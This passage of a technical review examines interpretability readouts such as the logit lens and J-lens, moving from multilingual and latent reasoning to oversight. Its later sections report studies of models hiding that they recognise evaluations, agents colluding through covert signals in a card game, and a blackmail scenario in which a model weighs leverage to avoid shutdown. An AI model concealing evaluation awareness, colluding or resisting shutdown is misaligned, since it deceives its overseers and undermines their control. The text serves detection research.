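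A more selective ablation disabled the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relay J-lens vectors between positions. This changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But it cut the rate at which the model reported an implanted thought from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce that rate. These heads therefore seem to matter much more for reporting a concept from earlier in the text than for ordinary prediction.

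### What happened in other models

Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B supports some of these results. Swaps of multilingual intermediates worked, and swaps in the naming task had a weak but positive effect. Nanda expects errors in J-lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for readouts. Subtracting a vector that only roughly matches a concept removes only part of that concept. Subtracting more of the vector compensates for this but also increases the error, which can disturb unrelated processing.

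Nanda's team ran into this difficulty with a new finding. On ambiguous sentences, the J-lens often showed single Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean" or "this sentence". The team subtracted these directions while Qwen replied to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognized the pun, but with the directions subtracted it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The effect also appeared with rhymes and requests for wordplay, but the team had chosen the prompts by hand and used the largest change that left the text coherent. Merely removing the directions, or subtracting them at a single position, had little effect. Nanda thinks the finding is probably real but notes that it is hard to rule out that such steering just damages the model.

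In forum comments, Viswanath describes an experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that challenges the idea that only the J-space matters. Viswanath split concept vectors into a J-space component and a remainder, and implanted each separately. The model reported the J-space component but denied noticing the remainder. A natural-language autoencoder, which learns to turn a hidden state into text and to reconstruct the state from that text, named the concept in the remainder nearly every time. When Viswanath combined the J-space component of one concept with the remainder of another, the model named only the first concept, while the autoencoder named both.

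The remainder also raised the log-probability of the concept's word by 21 nats, although the model never named it. Even after an increase of 21 nats, which multiplies a probability by about 1.3 billion, a word that starts at $e^{-30}$ would reach only $e^{-9}$, or about 1 in 8,000. If the split removed the word's J-lens direction, the J-lens would predict almost no increase. The increase would then have to come from something that an average of small changes does not capture, such as a strong nonlinear response to a large implanted vector.

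Viswanath's results agree with the Anthropic experiments on what the model reports, and suggest that the remainder can affect the output in other ways. They are hard to apply to ordinary processing because Viswanath implanted every concept artificially. The autoencoder can recover a concept from most of its vector, which shows that the information is there, but an implanted vector may have effects that the model's own representations don't. Viswanath also found that reports became gradually more common as the J-space component included more J-lens vectors, so the boundary between the J-space and the rest depends partly on how many vectors a researcher allows. These are informal results from one person, and they would be stronger evidence if they held for concepts that arise during a real task.

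Another kind of test checks whether the model responds differently to changes along J-lens vectors than to changes along other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, start from the common assumption that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts' directions must then overlap, and the model has to suppress the resulting interference. It should therefore respond more strongly to a change along a single concept's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two.

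They rotate a hidden state towards a chosen direction by an increasing angle, until its effect on a late layer passes a threshold. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the angles this takes for two directions separately. For a mixture of the two, with proportions set by $\varphi$, they fit the required angle $\alpha$ with

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

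For an even mixture of two equally effective directions, this gives $\sin\alpha = 2^{1/2 - 1/p}\sin\alpha_1$. If $p = 2$, the mixture works as well as either direction alone. In six models, directions from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", had a $p$ of about 2.3. This is a small effect, since the sine of the angle must be only about 5% larger for an even mixture than for either direction alone. Directions from sparse autoencoders also had a $p$ above 2, while random directions stayed close to 2. In a toy model with known concept directions, $p$ fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the test directions away from the true ones.

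In a forum post, Ferreira da Silva reports applying the test to J-lens vectors in Qwen3.6-27B, at Nanda's suggestion. At layer 36 of 64, the vectors for 100 pairs of Chinese words did not show the pattern expected of concept directions, while directions from contrasting prompts did. Ferreira da Silva concludes that J-lens vectors don't line up with the model's own concept directions. The result made Ferreira da Silva less confident in the J-lens and, because other evidence for the J-lens is good, less confident in the test too.

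The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because directions from contrasting prompts are mean differences, which can be nearly perpendicular to the J-lens vector for the same concept. A J-lens vector could therefore fail the test and still work in a swap. The choice of words may also matter. The test requires pairs of nearly perpendicular vectors, and only one English pair met the cosine limit of 0.1, so the main result uses Chinese words. Running the test on mean-difference vectors for the same Chinese words would help show whether the lens or the choice of words explains the result.

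## Studies that infer a line of reasoning from readouts alone

Several well-known claims about how language models reason were first based on patterns in readouts, before anyone had tested the claims with interventions. Researchers have inferred that multilingual models think in English, that some models search through options in vectors instead of words, and that models often keep writing out reasoning after they have settled on an answer. In each case, more than one account of the model's reasoning fits the readouts.

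### English words on the way to a Chinese answer

Llama 2 was trained on a corpus that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, yet it can complete simple tasks in Chinese. It might do so by translating the task into English, solving it and translating the answer back. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to look for signs of this. Their prompts gave four words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth word to translate, such as the French "fleur". They chose 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English equivalents, so they could read the probabilities of words such as 花 and "flower" directly. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output, which would have removed any English they were looking for.

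In the 80-layer model, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The English word was then more probable until about layer 70, and the Chinese word was more probable in the last ten layers. The same order appeared in the smaller models and in a task where the model had to supply the word missing from a definition.

A general preference for common words would have favoured "the", so the hidden state must have contained something specific to flowers. But Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that the model translates into English. They also measured how closely a hidden state $h$ points towards the unembedding rows $w_v$, compared with how closely the rows point towards one another:

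$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_v \cos^2(w_v, h)}{\mathrm{mean}_{u,v} \cos^2(w_u, w_v)}.$$

This "token energy" $E$ stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30%, so most of the middle-layer state had little to do with the vocabulary. They interpret the results to mean that the model works with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

A small example shows how such a concept could produce the whole pattern. Let $c$, $e$ and $z$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that stand for the concept of a flower, English and Chinese. Suppose the row for "flower" is $1.1(c + e)$ and the row for 花 is $c + z$. A hidden state of $10c$ has no language component, but it gives "flower" a score of 11 and 花 a score of 10. If later layers add $2z$, the score for 花 rises to 12 and 花 becomes the top entry. The readout changes from English to Chinese although the state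 never had an English component. This happens because a vocabulary readout has no entry for a concept without a language, so its top entry always belongs to some language.

Nanda raises a similar possibility. Words with the same meaning probably have similar rows that differ mainly by language, and English rows may be longer because English tokens are more common. A small difference in length would be enough to favor the English word. In the largest Llama 2, the rows average 1.52 in length, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and normalized hidden states have a length of about 90. At a cosine of 0.1, an average row scores 13.7 and a row one standard deviation longer scores 15.8, which makes its token about eight times as probable. Comparing the row lengths of the English and Chinese test words would show how much of the English lead this explains.

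The tokenizer may contribute too. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese version rose alongside the English one or faster. In French, German and Russian, the English version still rose first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. For many words in those three languages, only the English version has a single token.

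### A shared concept, or English?

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the idea of a concept shared across languages by moving hidden states between prompts. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last position from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layers up to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. Copying at layers 12 to 16 produced "limone", Italian for lemon, and copying at later layers produced "libro", Italian for book. The output language therefore reached this position at an earlier layer than the concept did.

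This result leaves open whether the model's representation of "book" depends on the language it read. Dumas and colleagues therefore took the hidden states at the word itself from five prompts, which gave it in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and put their average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each state is a shared concept $c$ plus a language part $l_i$, then

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} (c + l_i) = c + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} l_i,$$

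and the concept survives. If each language has its own version of the concept, the average should be a muddle. In fact, the average made the correct Chinese word more probable than a single state did. The same happened in five other models, including Aya 23, which was built to be multilingual. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain.

The experiment counts strongly against a separate translation route for each pair of languages. It doesn't rule out English as the common form, because the average would also work if the model had already turned "Buch", "boek" and "libro" into English before they were averaged. To test whether the common form is English, researchers would have to remove from the average whatever distinguishes English from other languages and see whether the model could still translate.

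Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that they do. They had four larger models each write 720 sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. As Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared where it wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but "the" did not appear where it wrote "le". Nouns and verbs often had an English equivalent in the readouts, but in Llama and Aya, articles and prepositions rarely did. Word frequency alone doesn't easily explain this, since "the" is far more common than "lake". The pattern fits well with concepts shared across languages, because French and English have the same concept of a lake but different grammar for articles.

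Schut and colleagues' second piece of evidence is that vectors made from English sentences steered the models towards a topic better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. They reason that in a universal space, vectors from every language should work about equally well. However, each vector is an estimate from a limited set of sentences, and a model trained mostly on English may give less noisy estimates in English. It would be fairer to compare the English vector with an average of vectors from several other languages. Results from Dumas and colleagues suggest that such an average could work well.

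An intervention in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* seems to come closest to showing that a model thinks in English. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 大 ("big"), and its J-lens readouts contained "big" and "bigger" as well as 大. When the researchers swapped the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). In this example, the directions behind the English words affected the answer, so the words were not just a side effect of how the lens scores tokens.

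Yet the swap can't show that the English part of those directions mattered. It moves the hidden state along the difference between two vectors, and both vectors belong to English words. If the vector for "big" is $c_{\text{big}} + e$ and the vector for "long" is $c_{\text{long}} + e$, then

$$(c_{\text{long}} + e) - (c_{\text{big}} + e) = c_{\text{long}} - c_{\text{big}}.$$

The English component $e$ cancels, so the swap changes only the concept. On this account, swapping the Chinese vectors for the same two words at the same depth should work about as well. If only the English swap worked, that would be much better evidence that the model translates into English internally. For now, a shared concept that lies closer to English words explains all these results without such translation.

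### Models that pass vectors instead of words

Most models that reason at length write their reasoning as text. Latent reasoning models replace some or all of that text with vectors, often called latent thoughts. Coconut, a method for training such models, uses the final hidden state at the last position as the next input, in place of a token's input embedding. After several such steps, the model goes back to producing words. Training starts with written reasoning and replaces its steps with latent thoughts in stages.

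CODI trains a single model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its steps, while the student produces a fixed number of latent thoughts and learns to match the teacher's hidden state just before the answer. The student leaves no written reasoning for an overseer to check, so researchers have turned to the logit lens.

Coconut's developers tested it on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about made-up categories. A puzzle might state that every dax is a wug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax, then ask whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. Other rules, such as "Every dax is a zug", lead to dead ends, so solving a puzzle means finding a path through a graph. The readouts seemed to spread over several possible next nodes and then concentrate on those leading to the answer. The developers interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores all branches in parallel. For CODI, several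 teams found intermediate results of arithmetic problems in the latent thoughts and described them as a scratchpad.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) asked whether these patterns depend on the mechanism that was supposed to explain them. They trained GPT-2 small with each method and added several controls. One control followed Coconut's training stages but used learned filler tokens in place of the fed-back vectors. Another kept the feedback but mixed up some of the training stages.

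The filler-token model showed the same search pattern as Coconut, so the pattern doesn't require feedback. The model with mixed-up stages had feedback but showed the opposite trend, with the probability of the right nodes falling as the search went deeper. On arithmetic, the filler-token model's readouts contained more correct intermediate results than CODI's, although it solved far fewer problems. In every model, the match between the order of thoughts and the order of steps fell sharply after the first steps.

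The filler-token model might still carry out a search of its own, because the extra positions give it room to compute. The control therefore shows that the readouts can't identify feedback as the cause, but not that they are meaningless. To find out whether the thoughts affect the answers, Aswal and colleagues removed them at test time:

| Model | Graph puzzles, with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Without |
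|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed-up stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's performance depended on its thoughts in arithmetic but hardly at all in the graph puzzles, where its readouts looked like a search.

Removal alone can mislead, because a model may fall back on another route when its thoughts are missing. The researchers therefore also ran each model on a different problem, restored the original hidden states at selected positions, and measured how far the output returned to the original:

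$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A recovery score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. On the graph puzzles, restoring the prompt positions recovered a great deal, but restoring the thoughts recovered nothing. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together gave the strongest recovery in CODI and both versions of Coconut. In the Coconut version with mixed-up stages, the thoughts strongly influenced the answers, but the model did better without them. Both can be true because the recovery score compares an output with the model's own earlier output, whether or not that earlier output was correct.

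### When latent thoughts do matter

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found the same independence in GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models they had fine-tuned with Coconut. Removing the latent thoughts lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point. In their readouts, however, the final answer dominated from the start, before the first latent thought, while a model trained to write out its steps favoured the correct next node first and the answer only at the end. They conclude that the fine-tuned model finds the answer while reading the question and then copies it through the thoughts.

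The two teams studied the same method on the same kind of puzzle, but only one saw a search, possibly because they used different probes. Aswal and colleagues had the model continue from the word "Every", which starts a rule in these puzzles, and compared the nodes at a given depth. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read the thoughts directly and compared all the nodes in the graph. Prompting the model for the next rule may cause it to compute a next step that it would not otherwise have computed.

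Small models trained from scratch gave different results. In a two-layer model, readouts of the thoughts gave the correct next node the most probability but left a substantial share on its wrong neighbours, as would be expected if the model keeps several options open. Removing the thoughts cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Both the readout and the intervention are consistent with a search, so a search is a much more plausible explanation here than in the fine-tuned models.

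Some of that drop may come from the training method. These models learned to name the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. The node a model names may therefore depend on the number of thoughts, and with no thoughts it may name the wrong one. The score of 13.8% is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, which suggests that the model often named neither option. Replacing the thoughts with those from another puzzle would be a better test because it would keep their number the same.

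The two groups also differ in more than pretraining, since the small models worked on simplified puzzles with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. Training from scratch also does not guarantee that a model uses its thoughts. In a comparison at equal parameter counts, a 12-layer model with a narrow residual stream scored 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without. The wide two-layer model scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without, averaged over three runs.

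In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) gave CODI a task where every intermediate result is known. The model must start with the first number, then repeatedly multiply by the next number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 4, 9 and 3, the intermediate result is $4 \times 9 + 1 = 37$. The next step gives $37 \times 3 + 1 = 112$, and the remainder, 12, is the answer.

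The logit lens showed the intermediate result at all six latent thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Liang and Pan then changed the second input and restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring it at the marker just before the thoughts could bring back every correct answer. Restoring it at the first thought brought accuracy back to around 80%, and at the second to around 70%. The intermediate result was still readable at the later thoughts, but restoring the hidden state there did not recover any accuracy.

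The later copies may still have been useful, because restoring a single copy leaves several wrong ones that can still affect the answer. When the researchers let the answer position attend to only one of these positions, any of the first four thoughts was enough for most of the accuracy. A readout that shows the same number six times therefore doesn't show which copies the model relies on.

With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results remained readable. The model might have been skipping steps, which this arithmetic sometimes allows. For example, multiplying a number by 25 and dividing by 50 leaves a remainder of 0 if the number is even and 25 if it is odd, so its exact value doesn't matter. If 50 is replaced with a prime number, multiplying by a nonzero number never discards information. The model was less accurate on those tasks, and the intermediate results largely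 disappeared from the readouts. Missing steps can therefore mean either that the model has found a shortcut or that it can't do the task.

### Timing the answer in written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, a readout might reveal whether it already had the answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested this with nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They split each written solution into steps and used the logit lens to find the probability of the correct answer's token at the end of each step. They counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They then recorded the share of steps at which the readout matched the text, meaning that the model was committed and had written the answer, or was not committed and had not written it.

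The average was 61.9%. In 58.0% of the mismatches they classified, the answer's probability barely changed while the model kept writing. They call these mismatches "confabulated steps" and interpret most of them as text written after the decision.

In a sample of 1,704 such steps, the answer's average probability was 0.851 and the committed answer never changed. Li and colleagues take this stability as evidence that the model was not really checking its work. But they selected these steps because the readout barely moved, so the stability is partly a result of the selection. They also found that cutting off the reasoning at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. However, steps that follow a commitment tend to come late, so cutting there probably left more of the reasoning in place than a random cut did.

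A different test gives better support. When the researchers replaced the text of steps that the readout had identified as purely confabulated, final accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. The readout had found text that the model could do without, which is useful even if the readout doesn't show the exact moment of decision.

### Why a late readout may not mean a late decision

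The inference is much weaker when the answer appears in the readout only as the model writes it. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B had to find the smallest value of an expression. In its second step it wrote an inequality that ended in 16, the correct answer, but the readout gave 16 a probability of 0.00. In the third step it wrote that the minimum was therefore 16, and the probability jumped to 1.00. The model had already derived 16 in the second step but did not state it as the answer until the third. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may track whether the model is stating the answer instead of whether it knows the solution.

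Such delays are likely because a middle layer can store an answer in a direction that has little effect on the unembedding's output. In the last layer, the logit lens also gives the model's actual next-token probabilities, so an answer that the model isn't about to write should score low there, even if the model has already settled on it. The measure tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong one looks undecided.

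Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found a related gap in letter counting. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models did little better than guessing among 1, 2 and 3 when asked how many times a letter occurs in a word such as "distribution". Yet simple classifiers could recover the correct count from early and middle layers, and some components in the last layers lowered that count's score. This shows that the information needed for an answer can be present without that answer ever having the highest vocabulary score. It doesn't prove that the models had counted, because a classifier may be adding up spelling information that the model itself never adds up.

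### Is the logit lens conservative?

Li and colleagues checked their logit lens readouts against Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and prompts the model to generate a description of it. Across 8,864 steps from three models, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at final layers. In nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes found an answer. Only the logit lens found one at 0.0% of steps in middle layers and 1.5% in final layers. They conclude that the lens is conservative, and that their scores for how well the writing matches the model's commitment are lower bounds.

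The first conclusion is reasonable if it means that the lens rarely finds an answer that Patchscopes doesn't. But that would also be true of a lens that never found any answer, and such a lens would agree with Patchscopes wherever Patchscopes found nothing. The middle-layer figures are compatible with a lens that almost never detects the answer at that depth. To judge the lens's reliability, we need to know how often both methods found the answer, but the agreement rate combines those steps with the ones where neither did.

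Patchscopes could also be wrong in some of the 24.4% of middle-layer steps where it alone found the answer, because the second run might work out the answer from a hidden state that contained only the question. Looking for a plausible wrong answer, as Zahedi and colleagues did for the J-lens, would show how often this happens. The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps, but it scores tokens with the same unembedding, so it could easily miss the same answers.

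The claim about lower bounds does not follow even if Patchscopes is always right. Suppose a model writes ten steps, settles on its answer at step 3 and states it at step 9. The text and the model's commitment differ at steps 3 to 8, so the true agreement is 40%. If the lens detects the answer only from step 7 onwards, the measured difference covers just two steps and the agreement score is 80%. Missing the answer at steps 3 to 6 therefore makes the text look like a more accurate record of the model's commitment than it was. Missing the answer after the model has written it lowers the score instead, so the score can be wrong in either direction.

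A conservative lens therefore supports the claim that a model had its answer early, provided that the detections are genuine. A late detection is much weaker evidence that the model was still working on the problem, because such a lens tends to miss answers that are already present. An overseer who accepts written reasoning as sincere because the answer appeared late in the readout is overlooking the possibility that the lens may have missed it earlier.

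The early detections also need checking. On one ProsQA puzzle, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, then wrote more than 30 further steps. But Li and colleagues also report that accuracy on ProsQA was near zero when models had to answer without written reasoning, compared with more than 94% with it. If the models have the answer by the first step, it is odd that they can't give it when asked directly. They may have answered in the wrong format, since even guessing should score about 50%. Otherwise, the readout may have picked up a word only because it was prominent in the puzzle.

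The researchers also removed the answer's direction $d$ from the hidden state to see whether the model depended on it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this deletes the component along $d$, but they tried strengths up to 10, and at 10 the component is reversed and nine times as large. For each case they reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. The largest effect was in the same distilled model on ProsQA, where 11 of 20 answers switched between right and wrong. Some outputs collapsed into repeated word fragments, so part of this effect is general damage.

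A more direct test would stop the model at the step where the answer first appears in the readout and ask for its answer immediately. If it answers correctly as often as it does after the full solution, it didn't need the later steps to reach the answer. If it can't answer yet, the readout showed the answer before the model had reached it.

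## Tests of readouts as evidence for oversight

An auditor can't rely on asking a model whether it recognized a test, because the question changes the prompt. The model's spontaneous remarks are also unreliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but it mentioned them less often without being asked (2.3% against 11.0%). Readouts might reveal recognition that a model doesn't mention, but researchers can test this only in cases where they know what the model recognized.

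### A model that marks when it thinks it is being tested

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* creates such cases with a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the section sign, §, to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After Qwen had learned this rule, they told it in a system prompt that it was an X100 model.

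At this stage, the model's transcripts also contained long passages of reasoning about whether it was being tested. The researchers used a second model to remove these passages, then trained the original model on 5,000 edited transcripts and afterwards on 31,644 pairs of better and worse responses. After this training, up to 20% of its answers on benchmarks of general ability still mentioned that the question looked like a test, but its answers elsewhere hardly ever did.

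The sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and in 14.8% of WildChat conversations, which come from real users. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared 5.0% of the time, rising to 94.3% when the system prompt announced an evaluation. When the system prompt denied that there was an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in that comparison. The sign therefore depends on the idea of being evaluated as well as on the format of the question.

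The sign mostly reflects one kind of awareness, though. The organism tended to use it on prompts where the original Qwen had remarked that the question looked like a test (a rank correlation of 0.42). The correlation with remarks that the user intended to evaluate the model was slightly negative (−0.09). In simulated workplaces where a model could commit blackmail or similar misconduct, the sign almost never appeared, even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. The results are therefore more informative about recognizing exam questions than about recognizing staged scenarios.

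### Predicting the mark

The researchers read hidden states at eleven points before the sign appeared. Three were in the user's message (the first token, the last token and an average over the last ten), and one was at the end of the header that opens the assistant's turn. Five were spread evenly from the start to the end of the reasoning, and two were 4 and 16 tokens into the response. They built every detection method on the original Qwen, so none could be fitted to the sign's meaning.

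For the J-lens, they measured how much probability it gave to certain groups of words. The broadest evaluation group $E$ included "exam", "benchmark", "score", "audit" and "fake", and the matching deployment group $D$ included "production", "customer", "real" and "app". The narrowest groups contained only "evaluation" and "deployment". Another readout copied one from Anthropic that compares "fictional" and "simulation" with a hundred unrelated nouns, such as "bicycle" and "kettle". If $p_\ell(v)$ is the J-lens probability of word $v$ at layer $\ell$, the broad score is

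$$s = \frac{1}{35}\sum_{\ell=24}^{58}\left[\log\sum_{v\in E}p_\ell(v)-\log\sum_{v\in D}p_\ell(v)\right].$$

They tried 22 such scores and judged each by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-).$$

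The table compares the J-lens with the best of ten linear probes and with an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state inserted into it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. All the methods did best at the header, before the model had begun to reason.

| Dataset | J-lens, broad groups | J-lens, Anthropic's two words | Best probe | Activation oracle |
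|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with clues to a test) | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with hints of a test) | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The researchers conclude that no method reliably detects unverbalized awareness. The J-lens has the best median, but they chose its score as the best of 22 using the same labels they tested it on. For the probes, they tested directions unrelated to evaluation. At the header, the 95th percentile of these directions' scores was 0.692, higher than the best real probe's score. A similar check for the J-lens might show that much of its lead comes from choosing the best of 22 scores.

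Another problem with the BBH results is that each prompt starts with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. At the first token of the user's message, the broad J-lens score reached 0.975 and Anthropic's two-word score 0.022. An AUC of 0.022 is as informative as 0.978 with the direction reversed, so both scores separate the prompts almost perfectly, even though the prompts differ at that point only in which of the two words came first. Leaving out BBH lowers the medians to 0.657 for the J-lens, 0.527 for the probe and 0.562 for the oracle.

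Anthropic's two words performed poorly partly because they did not suit the test. "Fictional" fits a staged scenario about blackmail, but a model that recognizes a multiple-choice exam is unlikely to represent that concept. To choose a word list, an auditor has to guess in advance what form the model's awareness of being tested will take.

The labels may also limit what any method could achieve. The researchers used one answer per prompt because the overall rate of signs hardly changed when they sampled again (it stayed between 62% and 65% on BBH over eight rounds). But the overall rate can be stable even if different prompts receive the sign each time. If every WildChat prompt had an independent 15% chance of receiving it, the overall rate would be stable, yet no readout taken before the answer could do better than 0.5. We would need to know how often the same prompt gets the same label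 to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the methods.

### Does the readout add anything to the text?

A commenter on Nanda's review preregistered an analysis that tested the public J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model organism that silently follows hints in its prompt. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, while a baseline that only counted words in the text scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set for calling the lens better.

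The commenter also ran the lens on versions of the prompts without hints, keeping the labels from the versions with hints. Since there was nothing to detect, a sound detector should score 0.5. The lens scored 0.591, which the commenter describes as chance and takes as a sign that it doesn't report concealment where there is none. However, the reported interval (0.532 to 0.659) excludes 0.5, so the lens probably picked up something about the questions themselves, such as which ones make the model more likely to use a hint. This is an informal result from one commenter, but more detection studies should compare readouts with a word count, because an overseer usually has the transcript anyway and a readout is useful only for what it adds.

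Supervised probes can do much better when researchers have labelled examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained a probe for each of several models with hidden goals. The probes separated lies from honest answers with a median AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for an earlier method that uses the model's score for "yes" or "no" when asked whether it lied. But an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding has no labelled examples of such lies to train on.

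The J-lens did better than a linear probe in one small comparison. Minerva-7B gave 29 wrong answers in a test where the right answer might still have been present internally. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports that the J-lens detected the right answer in 25 of these cases and the probe in 14 when both used the same layers. The probe detected it in 18 at its best layer, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The task also favours a vocabulary readout because the target is a particular word that the researchers know in advance.

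### Words that colluding agents share

Labels are also scarce for collusion, in which several AI agents secretly work together against the task they were given. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) had the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash play all four agents in a set of scenarios. In 50 of the runs, two agents had private instructions to collude. Just before each colluder replied, the researchers checked whether the J-lens's top ten words at any of 20 middle layers included one that suggested misrepresentation, concealment or remorse.

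Words for misrepresentation, remorse or concealment appeared for 86 of the 100 colluders, but also for 33 of the same 100 agents when they had honest instructions. Words for remorse were much more specific to collusion, appearing for 51 colluders and 3 honest agents. Words for concealment appeared for 14 colluders and 1 honest agent. At least 29 of the 33 honest agents must therefore have had a word for misrepresentation. These words may have appeared for innocent reasons, since an honest agent that discusses a disputed audit also has to think about false claims.

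To detect collusion without a list of suspicious words, Molinari and Bettineschi looked for words that two agents share with each other more than with anyone else. They write each agent's hidden state as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors. Let $z_{i,c}$ be the share of agent $i$'s total weight that falls on word $c$, and let $g_{ij,c} = \sqrt{z_{i,c}\,z_{j,c}}$. For agents 1 and 2 out of four, the method computes

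$$g_{12,c} - \tfrac{1}{4}\,(g_{13,c} + g_{14,c} + g_{23,c} + g_{24,c})$$

and replaces negative values with zero. If agents 1 and 2 each put 4% of their weight on "secretly" and the other two put none, the result is 0.04. If all four put 4% on it, the result is $0.04 - 0.04 = 0$. The method averages these values over words, layers and turns, and the pair with the highest average determines the score for the run.

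Averaged over four models, the AUCs were:

| Scenarios | Shared words | List of collusion words | Probe trained on labelled collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with similar roles | 0.921 | 0.745 | 0.993 |
| Hidden signals in a card game | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Agents with different roles | 0.519 | 0.652 | 0.729 |

The result in the last row follows from the method's assumption that honest agents are interchangeable. In a team of one developer and three reviewers, two honest reviewers share words that the developer doesn't. The researchers stated the assumption before these results, so an overseer can tell when not to use the method. These scenarios also provided only one observation per agent, which makes detection harder.

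In the card game, one player used small talk to tell a partner whether the card count was negative, neutral or "hot". The researchers swapped the partner's J-lens coordinates for "Negative" and "HOT" at every position except the one where it gave its answer. The partner then read 57% of negative hands as hot, up from 2%. Swapping the coordinates for random pairs of words had no such effect, so the partner used the "Negative" and "HOT" directions to decode the signal.

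All the colluders had read instructions to collude, and the honest agents had not. The readouts may therefore partly reflect the instructions, so it is hard to predict how well either method would work on agents that began to collude without instructions.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's audits, reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from transcripts of suspicious or deliberately tempting situations. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could use an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. The J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, and "survival" and "shutdown" as it read about the plan to shut it down, before it had written anything.

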